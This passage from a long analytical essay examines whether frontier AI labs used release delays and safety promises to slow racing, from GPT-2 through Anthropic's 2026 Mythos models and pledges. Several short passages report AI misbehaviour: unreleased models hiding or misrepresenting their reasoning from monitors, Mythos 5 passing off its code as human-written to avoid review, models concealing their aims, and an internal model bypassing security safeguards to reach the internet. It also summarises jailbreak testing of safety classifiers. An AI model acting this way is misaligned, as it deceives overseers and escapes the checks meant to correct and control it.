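| Mythos Preview | February 2026 | June 2026, as a newer model of the same class | 15 weeks | Repairing software and building safeguards against misuse |

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company had trained four versions, ranging from 124 million to about 1.5 billion weights. It published the smallest at once, the next two in May and August, and the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse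 on social media. Most of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, so it is largely the company's review of its own decision.

Releasing GPT-2 in stages let OpenAI study a small version before deciding whether to release a larger one. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company also hoped to give society time to adapt. It signed agreements with four outside research groups, some of which could study the larger versions before their public release.

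The most useful results for the release decision came from Cornell University, where researchers showed people the most readable of the fake news stories that GPT-2 wrote. Readers found stories from the version with 355 million weights credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions, with 774 million and 1.5 billion weights, scored about 75%, close to real New York Times articles. In a follow-up without hand-picked stories, going from 774 million weights to 1.5 billion made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. So once the 774-million version was public in August, releasing the largest one would add little to the danger.

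OpenAI also worked on detecting text written by GPT-2. A simple program could tell the smallest model's writing from human writing 88% of the time, but the largest model's only 74% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A better detector was about 95% accurate, and OpenAI published it alongside the largest model. The company also watched online forums for people planning to misuse GPT-2. It found some discussion, mostly among people who knew little about machine learning, and thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted it. The discussion had declined by mid-May.

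All this concerned misuse and bias. GPT-2 was too weak for anyone to learn much from it about controlling advanced AI. OpenAI also kept building stronger models. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several people who later founded Anthropic worked out in 2019 the "scaling laws" that show how predictably models improve as they grow. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, partly because of those results.

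Others soon caught up. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and intended to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Two researchers at Brown University did publish a similar model in August 2019, partly to show that it was possible. OpenAI concluded that secrecy could not work for long, because it had already described the model, and people with enough motivation could build their own. It also admitted that it had mostly been unable to find out how far other people's attempts had got. Any lab that wants to use a lead for safety work needs to know how close its rivals are, and OpenAI found this hard in 2019 even though nobody was trying to hide a frontier model from it.

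Solaiman and colleagues warned that each additional partner that shares a model makes a leak or a hack more likely. Three years later, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted computers and planned to publish the weights later. Solaiman recounts that somebody leaked them after 12 days.

By November, OpenAI had found little sign of misuse, which could mean that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but the worry "highly reasonable" at the time. The delay set an example for others. The developers of GROVER, a model that wrote and detected fake news, released it in steps, and the AI company Hugging Face kept some of its models private. OpenAI's staged release also produced a detector and a template for sharing models with researchers. These results made the nine-month delay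 worthwhile, even though the model turned out to be safe to publish.

### GPT-4

OpenAI instead kept GPT-4's existence secret while it prepared the launch, from early August 2022 until the release on 14 March 2023.

OpenAI's GPT-4 System Card and technical report describe how more than 50 outside experts, in fields including cybersecurity and biological risk, tried to get dangerous answers out of early versions of the model. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse such requests, and reported that the finished GPT-4 answered requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The group now called METR tested whether early versions could acquire resources and copy themselves to other computers, and found them ineffective at it. This was an early test for loss of control, but most of the effort went into safeguards against misuse.

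Such work is hard to separate from product development, because a model that follows instructions and makes fewer mistakes is safer in some ways and also easier to sell. In November OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and over the following months it learned how the public uses and abuses a chatbot. It used those lessons to adjust GPT-4, but the launch also started the rush among its competitors.

Microsoft launched a version of GPT-4 in its Bing chatbot in early February, five weeks before OpenAI announced and released the model, and the chatbot soon insulted and threatened some users. A developer that holds a model back for safety work gains less from the delay if a commercial partner can launch it sooner.

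OpenAI does not seem to have rushed into training a successor to GPT-4. In April 2023 Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. His remark does not show what OpenAI did in the autumn of 2022, or whether it held off out of caution.

Rivals could hardly respond to GPT-4 before they had seen it, and after its release they needed nearly a year to match it on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's forecasters had thought that delaying the release by another six months would reduce the pressure on competitors. If OpenAI had waited that long and its rivals had kept to the same dates, GPT-4 would still have come out more than five months before any better model. OpenAI could not have known this in March 2023, but of the four labs' decisions, this is the one where a lab most clearly had lead time to spare. OpenAI used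 about seven months of that lead on the release, and no one has shown that it used the rest to slow down.

### The first Claude

Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company was trying not to accelerate the field. It generally did not publish its capabilities research, and it was wary even of demonstrating what a frontier model could do, because a demonstration can encourage rivals even if it reveals no methods.

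This is the only one of the four delays that the developer describes as time for general safety research rather than for preparing a particular model for release. Anthropic argued that such research needs large models. Some methods do not work on small ones, including constitutional AI and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. The company also expected some of the most serious dangers to appear only in systems close to human ability.

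However, Anthropic called constitutional AI and similar methods "alignment capabilities", and noted that they are often economically valuable. Researchers who spent 2022 making Claude more helpful and honest were also preparing a product. Anthropic has not said how it divided its staff between safety and other work that year, or whether it delayed training stronger models. It argued that safety researchers would achieve much less if they fell far behind the frontier, which suggests that it did not delay that training.

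Then OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 8 March 2023, Anthropic had begun deploying Claude, writing that the gap between Claude and the best public models was now smaller. Anthropic had little reason left to wait, since the public had already seen an impressive chatbot and investors were looking for the next one.

Anthropic gave up the chance to be first when it chose not to launch a chatbot in the summer of 2022. Its restraint may have given everyone some time, because a launch then might have started the boom several months earlier. But Claude might equally have attracted much less attention than ChatGPT did.

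Anthropic's rule was to wait until other companies' products had come closer to its own, so the release date depended on its competitors rather than on what its researchers had learned. A careful lab that follows this rule will release its model soon after a less careful one does, even if the safety work is unfinished. Because some gap remained, Claude could still have put some pressure on other labs, though far less than it would have a year earlier.

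### Mythos Preview and its partners

Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger in 2026. Before the company announced Mythos Preview, the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker crash any machine running it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a computer. Mowshowitz contrasts this with the "amorphous fear" behind the decision to hold back GPT-2.

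From 7 April, 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations could use Mythos to find and repair flaws, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. The company noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model.

The partners soon found far more flaws than anyone could fix. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often depends on volunteers. Anthropic gave these figures for high-severity and critical flaws on 22 May:

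| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | About 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The reported flaws include 175 that nobody had checked first, because some maintainers preferred to receive them immediately. Maintainers had patched about 14% of the serious flaws they knew of. Anthropic expected more patches, since it was still early in the 90 days it allows before making a flaw public. It also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

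Companies that could repair their own code did better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The delay clearly helped such companies. Volunteers had too few people to check and write repairs, and a few more months of access to the model would do little about that without more help.

#### From "yet to develop" to general release

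Anthropic also had to build safeguards. On 22 May it wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to release a model of this class. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which Anthropic published on 2 June, said the company still had to develop them. A week later, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale.

Fable 5 uses a newer model than Mythos Preview, with slightly better cyber skills. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen each conversation. If they detect a request about hacking or most areas of biology and chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Testers who were offered rewards for breaking the safeguards found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests, in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards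 one in a brief test.

Anthropic's sudden change of view looks less strange given that it had also changed what it required of its safeguards. On 2 June it wanted them to be both strong and precise. The ones it released were strong but, as it admitted, imprecise, and they blocked many harmless requests. Anthropic accepted this so that it could release the model sooner. That was a reasonable choice, but it also shows that a lab under commercial pressure can meet its condition for release partly by changing the condition.

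One classifier instead stops Fable 5 from helping to develop frontier language models, for example by designing AI chips or training systems. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers who might lack comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. In the earlier example, Alder lost half its lead when Birch used Alder's new model for research. A classifier that worked perfectly would let Alder sell the model without this loss, which would also benefit Alder's business.

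On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners, which had fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not comply without shutting both models down for everyone. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials seemed to be reacting to a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. The government relaxed the controls on 30 June. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic then promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

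#### What the delay cost Anthropic

In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei said that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead because of this delay.

It matters whether he meant a lead in selling models or in developing them. By holding back Mythos Preview, Anthropic lost part of its time as the seller of the best model, as Alder did when it held back a release. But Anthropic did not use up its lead in development, because it never stopped working on stronger models. Its staff had Mythos Preview throughout, and in April the company was already developing its next models, one of which was on sale by June.

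Protection against hackers improved over the fifteen weeks and the model became stronger, but it did not become better behaved. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse than Mythos Preview and about as well as Opus 4.8, and people found its written reasoning harder to follow.

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but some were quicker. OpenAI announced in August that its next model, Astra, might pose critical cyber risks. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 that month, so defenders had about four months before attackers could download a comparable model. Fable 5 did not end this head start in June, as long as its classifiers worked.

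OpenAI also delayed Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's position that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. By early September OpenAI planned a broad release, with the strongest cyber capabilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI seems to have followed Anthropic's example, but it also had other reasons to be careful. The government had asked it to limit an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

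#### Who chose the defenders

Critics objected to the choice of partners as well as the delay. The analyst firm ABI Research pointed out that Anthropic had largely left out the European Union, and that OpenAI was among those criticising the restricted release. ITPro noted that the launch partners Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Apple had supported Anthropic in its legal fight with the US Department of Defense, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Working with such powerful companies might give Anthropic more leverage over the government.

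A simpler explanation for the choice is that these companies maintain software that billions of people use. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. This partly addressed the complaint about geography, though Anthropic still decided who could join.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed a remedy five years earlier. A neutral "staged release board" would choose who gets early access to a model. Outside testers could then publish unflattering results without worrying that the developer would shut them out next time. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. By October it had set up three levels of access for security professionals, but still ran the scheme itself.

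### Keeping the strongest models inside the lab

Some models may never reach the public. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had no plans to release "Model 2", which its staff were using heavily for coding, longer tasks and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it routinely trains exploratory models of this kind, and the improvement over Mythos 5 was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

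By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the companies could safely release some of their unreleased models, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved hard or impossible to control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or written a misleading version of it. The employees disagreed about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones.

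If only a lab's employees can use a model, criminals cannot query it and rivals cannot distil it. The lab could still earn money by using the model for science or by selling products that draw on it, without giving customers direct access. It could also keep the whole benefit of the model for its own research.

That last advantage is the most worrying for people who fear a race, because the lab may progress as fast as before, or faster, while everyone else learns less about how far it has got. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such secrecy makes it harder to maintain an understanding about pace. It would also bring about what supporters of open release fear most, that one or two companies hold abilities nobody else can examine.

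Employees may be harder to harm than the general public, but a model that nobody can control is particularly dangerous on their computers, where it can reach the company's code and help train its successors. Mills reports that unreleased models have already caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face. Anthropic found problems in its safety processes only after its staff had started using Mythos Preview. It also listed faults in Mythos 5, which had tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

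Anthropic's spokesperson gave much the same answer about internal-only models, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. It also said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

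If Anthropic is right, the most important time to delay an uncontrollable model is before the lab's own staff start to rely on it. In these four cases, the developers reported only one such delay, which held Mythos Preview back from wide internal use for 24 hours.

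## What labs promised about racing, and what became of the promises

Holding back Mythos Preview did not slow the training of Anthropic's next model. Several labs have promised to do more than withhold a model, stating in writing when they would pause, make way for a rival or devote more resources to safety. They made most of these promises early, when they were easy to keep. Their later actions are some of the best evidence on whether a leading lab would use its lead to work on safety.

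### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic made much the same claim in 2026 when it commented on doing safety from second place.

The Charter also contains a rare promise to leave a race. OpenAI feared that a race in the last stage of work on AGI might leave no time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

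This promise applies if OpenAI is behind, and keeping it could lengthen the leading lab's lead. Suppose Alder, the invented lab from earlier, is four months ahead of Birch and nine months ahead of a third lab. If Birch stops competing and helps Alder, Alder has nine months for safety work instead of four, along with Birch's staff and chips. But OpenAI did not promise to slow down if it was ahead.

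The promise also left OpenAI to decide which projects were value-aligned and safety-conscious. Its founders had started the company because they distrusted DeepMind, then the strongest candidate, so it was never clear that any serious rival would qualify.

Even so, OpenAI went on citing the clause. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, listed the clause among the arrangements meant to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. Another was a cap on shareholders' returns, which would give the company less reason to take catastrophic risks for profit. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025.

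OpenAI issued new principles in April 2026 that leave out the clause, and Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. The original Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the clause intact, so the company had two statements of principle that differed on this point.

Altman's April blog post suggests a reason for the change. He compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and thought the only remedy was to share the technology widely so that nobody had the ring. Someone who believes this has little reason to help one project finish first, however careful it is. But the Charter warned of a race that left no time for precautions, and sharing the technology does not provide that time.

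Anthropic was the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help in 2026. It was about three weeks ahead on Epoch AI's index in August, and Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors. OpenAI kept competing. It could reasonably argue that a three-week lead is too small to show who will finish first, but in a close race the lead will nearly always be too small to show that.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

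In July 2023, OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

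The pledge would have been less generous than it sounded even if OpenAI had kept it. The 20% applied to the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, and its supply has grown enormously since. If that supply had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been only 2.5% of the total by mid-2026. OpenAI also did not say publicly whether the team would get its share at once or a little each year, so outsiders could not check progress. In principle the company has until July 2027 to deliver, perhaps by counting safety work in other teams.

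Chips that run safety experiments cannot train the next model, so a lab that keeps a pledge to reserve computing power for safety gives up some speed. OpenAI would have given up little in 2023, when nobody had matched GPT-4. Its reported refusals to provide that computing power therefore suggest that a lab would be unlikely to keep such a pledge with a rival three weeks behind, although the evidence comes mostly from people on the side that lost the argument.

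### The dispute after Claude 3

Anthropic's first promise about racing was much vaguer. In its early years the company avoided publishing capabilities research and held back the first Claude because it did not want to speed up the field. Some outsiders took this to mean that Anthropic would stay close to the frontier without advancing it.

In early 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it advertised as better than its rivals on most of the common tests. On Epoch AI's index the model narrowly took first place from GPT-4. Critics accused the company of breaking a promise, which people at Anthropic said it had never made.

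In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion from 2026, one critic recalls asking many Anthropic employees in person about what looked like a broken promise not to advance AI capabilities. Many disputed that the company had broken a promise. In almost every conversation, employees contrasted any vague assurances about capabilities with the company's scaling policy, which they called an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold Anthropic to.

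The critics have a stronger case that Anthropic went against the spirit of what it said than that it broke an explicit promise. When a company says it is holding a model back to avoid accelerating the field, it encourages people to expect similar restraint later. But Anthropic had also written that it would release Claude once the gap with public models had narrowed, and it left itself free to decide how narrow the gap had to be. Claude 3 also had only a small effect on the frontier. OpenAI retook first place six weeks later, and may already have had a better model when Claude 3 came out.

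The dispute is still a useful warning about unwritten promises. An investor, a recruit and a journalist can each leave a conversation with a different idea of what a company has agreed to, and the company can sincerely deny that any of them is right. Employees were right that the scaling policy was a firmer basis for trust, but Anthropic rewrote it less than two years after Claude 3.

### The pause condition in Anthropic's scaling policy

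The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was Anthropic's most specific promise to slow down. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and, for each, a required set of protections called an AI Safety Level. If a model was about to reach the next capability level and Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place, the company would pause development and deployment until it could.

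Anthropic's commitment also covered training. As quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its safety procedures. A lab with inadequate safeguards would therefore have had to use its lead for the pause, or fall behind if it had no lead.

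This rule gave everyone at the company a reason to finish the safeguards on time, since a late security project could delay the next model. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it launched the model with the next level of protections. The rule had its intended effect without a pause, but it was never tested in the harder case, where the safeguards were not ready and a rival was close behind.

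Employees understood that this was the point. The critic who asked about Claude 3 reports hearing from staff more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast", like Odysseus, who had himself tied up before sailing past the Sirens because he knew he would later want to be let go.

#### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the promise and with a different emphasis. The company now makes safety recommendations for the whole industry and sets out its own plans separately in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It also publishes risk reports on its models, some of which outside reviewers examine.

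Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the old policy's benefits and shortcomings, and wanted to be more open about how it makes decisions. Its main argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", which could make the world less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that the company had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, which had not happened. Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

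This is a serious argument, and Scott Alexander makes much the same one against stopping alone. But Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it also had competitors and no regulation. A promise to pause would matter most under strong competition, so the arrival of that competition is an odd reason to drop the promise.

A better defence is that the company changed the rule openly before it had to break it. A promise to pause gives the public false comfort if nobody expects the company to keep it, and governments may learn more from detailed risk reports than they ever did from a threat to stop. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility, but a lab makes a binding commitment in order to limit its own flexibility.

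Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview on the day the new policy took effect, so the company dropped the pause condition just as it acquired a model with much more dangerous skills than any it had released. The timing does not show that the model caused the change, which must have taken months to draft.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. Many expected Anthropic to keep making some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. They also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep, reasoning that would reverse the race to the top.

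The change reaches beyond one company because, as GovAI notes, these policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but leaves much of the content to them. A company may now face legal consequences for ignoring a firm written promise to pause, which makes such promises more reliable. But a vague plan is much easier to comply with, so the law also gives companies a reason to write weaker promises.

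### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic's old policy always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed for loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. The October 2024 version went further, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

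OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar clauses in 2025. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said that some measures do much less good unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

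OpenAI's clause is narrower. It applies only after a release and requires a public announcement, whereas Google DeepMind could hold back a protection because other companies have not adopted it yet. Both clauses are understandable, because if anyone can download a model that helps with hacking, strict limits on a similar model inconvenience customers without stopping many criminals.

The clauses are harder to defend when the risk is loss of control, because a second uncontrollable model adds another chance of disaster even if the first is already running. One developer's use of its clause could also trigger another's. Suppose a careless developer releases a dangerous system, Birch relaxes its safeguards in response, and Alder then relaxes its own because two of its competitors have. The developer with the weakest protections would have influenced everyone else's, which is what Anthropic said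 it wanted to avoid.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Time, which saw the policy before publication, reported that Anthropic promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. The company also promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still lists the appendix.

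The new rule turns the lead-time argument into company policy. Anthropic would slow down only while it had a lead, whereas the old rule required a pause whenever the safeguards were inadequate, regardless of who was ahead.

Anthropic judges both conditions itself, and each gives it room to avoid a delay. Public rankings in the summer of 2026 differed on whether Anthropic had a real lead, so its leaders could have defended either answer. On the risk of catastrophe, the company said in August that its models needed no pause if it followed its own safeguards. A three-week lead would also mean a short delay. The promise is worth much more if Anthropic gets a long lead, or if its closest rivals agree to slow down with it.

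### What Anthropic told its investors

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document an American company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. Companies must use the prospectus to warn investors about anything that could seriously harm them, so it is a good place to look for how a lab expects its promises to hurt its business.

Anthropic's unusual risk warnings fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic also told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Misaligned models could therefore undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. The company added that its models had become better at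 getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their aims, and that it might become less able to measure their alignment.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found little sign outside these passages that the company would slow down. By his reading, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but would limit the pace of frontier development only if the whole industry did. He also identifies "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. While the company was telling investors that its future depended on this, Amodei was publicly calling for a limit on how fast AI improves itself.

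These positions do not strictly contradict each other. A limit that applied to everyone would slow Anthropic's rivals too, and the company could still close the loop at a safer speed. But together the positions give investors no reason to expect Anthropic to make a large sacrifice alone.

Anthropic's spending plans support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and at that rate covering the commitments would take almost 12 years. Anthropic can pay much sooner if revenue keeps growing as it has, by 45% in that quarter alone, but growth that fast probably requires better models at regular intervals. These contracts make a long pause much harder to afford.

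On the other hand, outside shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to race. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its work affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a company they own. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which he regards as a body for good governance more than for AI safety.

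If Anthropic does not slow down, its leaders will find it hard to blame Wall Street, because they arranged to keep control and told investors in advance that profit would not always come first. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much the company is willing to sacrifice for safety, to make Anthropic look like a normal business. The company's announcement a month later gives his view some support.

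### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. On November 30, Amodei announced a delay to pretraining until at least January and a 14-day wait before a new frontier model is allowed to help with capabilities research.

Anthropic's delay is the clearest case so far of a leading lab delaying training without an accident prompting it. Amodei said the decision was proactive and did not follow any safety or security incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at some disadvantage against competitors.

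Anthropic also used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It is hard to tell from the number how serious the issues were. But attackers who stole a model's weights could quickly end its developer's lead, so security work protects that lead as well as the public.

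#### How much the steps slow progress

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of both steps. In the model, the six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

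The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new generation of models. Lifland assumes in his estimates that the wait stays in force while AI takes over AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. Both analyses also covered the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

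| Step | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do all AI research | About 2 months |
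| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are so short because a waiting lab can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. All the figures depend on one model of a process nobody has observed, so the two analyses do not independently confirm each other. Lifland describes wide uncertainty around the medians. His figures for the longer wait also assume, generously, that it applies to every small improvement, but Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier, and the company would have to decide which ones do.

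#### Häggström's objection

Häggström could hardly find words for how inadequate 14 days is. He estimated that the waits would gain 84 days over six generations of Claude, which assumes that all useful work on capabilities stops during each wait. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days suggests that even 84 days was too generous, though the two estimates have slightly different end points.

Häggström objects even more strongly to the condition Amodei attaches to a longer wait. Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, but has committed Anthropic to only 14. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay or prevent it, whatever competitors do. By that reasoning, Anthropic could not excuse a shorter wait on the grounds that OpenAI might not wait as long.

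Amodei defends the shorter wait as an experiment and a "first small step" that the company may lengthen. He sees no danger in using models for routine jobs such as filtering data, which AI companies have done for years. He wants to avoid a model building its successor, which then builds the next, with no human involvement or understanding. A wait draws a line between the two that people can check, and guarantees at least some time before a new model starts work on its replacement. It also gives staff two weeks to look for problems first, which addresses the fear in Anthropic's prospectus that a misaligned model might interfere with the training of later ones.

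Lifland agrees that the 14-day wait is useful practice and calls its effect "non-negligible", but he wants a much longer wait. He also doubts Amodei's apparent belief that a domestic slowdown can make the risk very small. He thinks this would take many years of slower progress, and so probably an international agreement.

Thirty-seven days is very little compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing could provide, but Anthropic was only about three weeks ahead of OpenAI in August. If Anthropic alone kept to the 14-day wait, it could lose that whole lead, since Lifland estimates a loss of two to four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would put it months behind. Häggström is right that the step does little for humanity's safety, and Amodei is right that Anthropic would probably lose first place if it took a much larger one. They disagree about whether losing first place is a good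 enough reason not to take the larger step.

#### What Anthropic has given up so far

The delay to pretraining used up much less lead time than the wait could. Three days would be about a seventh of a three-week lead. In the first case of the break-even table, a careful developer had to use more than seven-ninths of its lead for its entry into the race to do any good. The comparison is a little unfair, since that calculation begins when models reach a dangerous level, and a lab that expects greater dangers later has reason to save its lead for them, as in Clymer's plan for Magma. But a lab that always expects a greater danger later could keep putting off using its lead until it no longer had one.

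Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, but rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement. Shares move for many reasons, though, and one morning's trading proves little. Customers may be more sensitive. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' earlier pledges to slow down had unsettled some of their startup customers.

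The record so far suggests that a leading lab will slow down voluntarily if it expects to lose only days, or perhaps weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic weakened or dropped promises that could have delayed them by months. Anthropic's recent behaviour is better than its prospectus led investors to expect, and its 14-day wait could put it at a growing disadvantage if it keeps waiting as AI takes over more of its research.

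January will be a better test. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. If a rival has released a stronger model by that point, an extension would show that Anthropic is willing to slow down even when it can see what it loses by waiting.

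## How much safety a few months can buy

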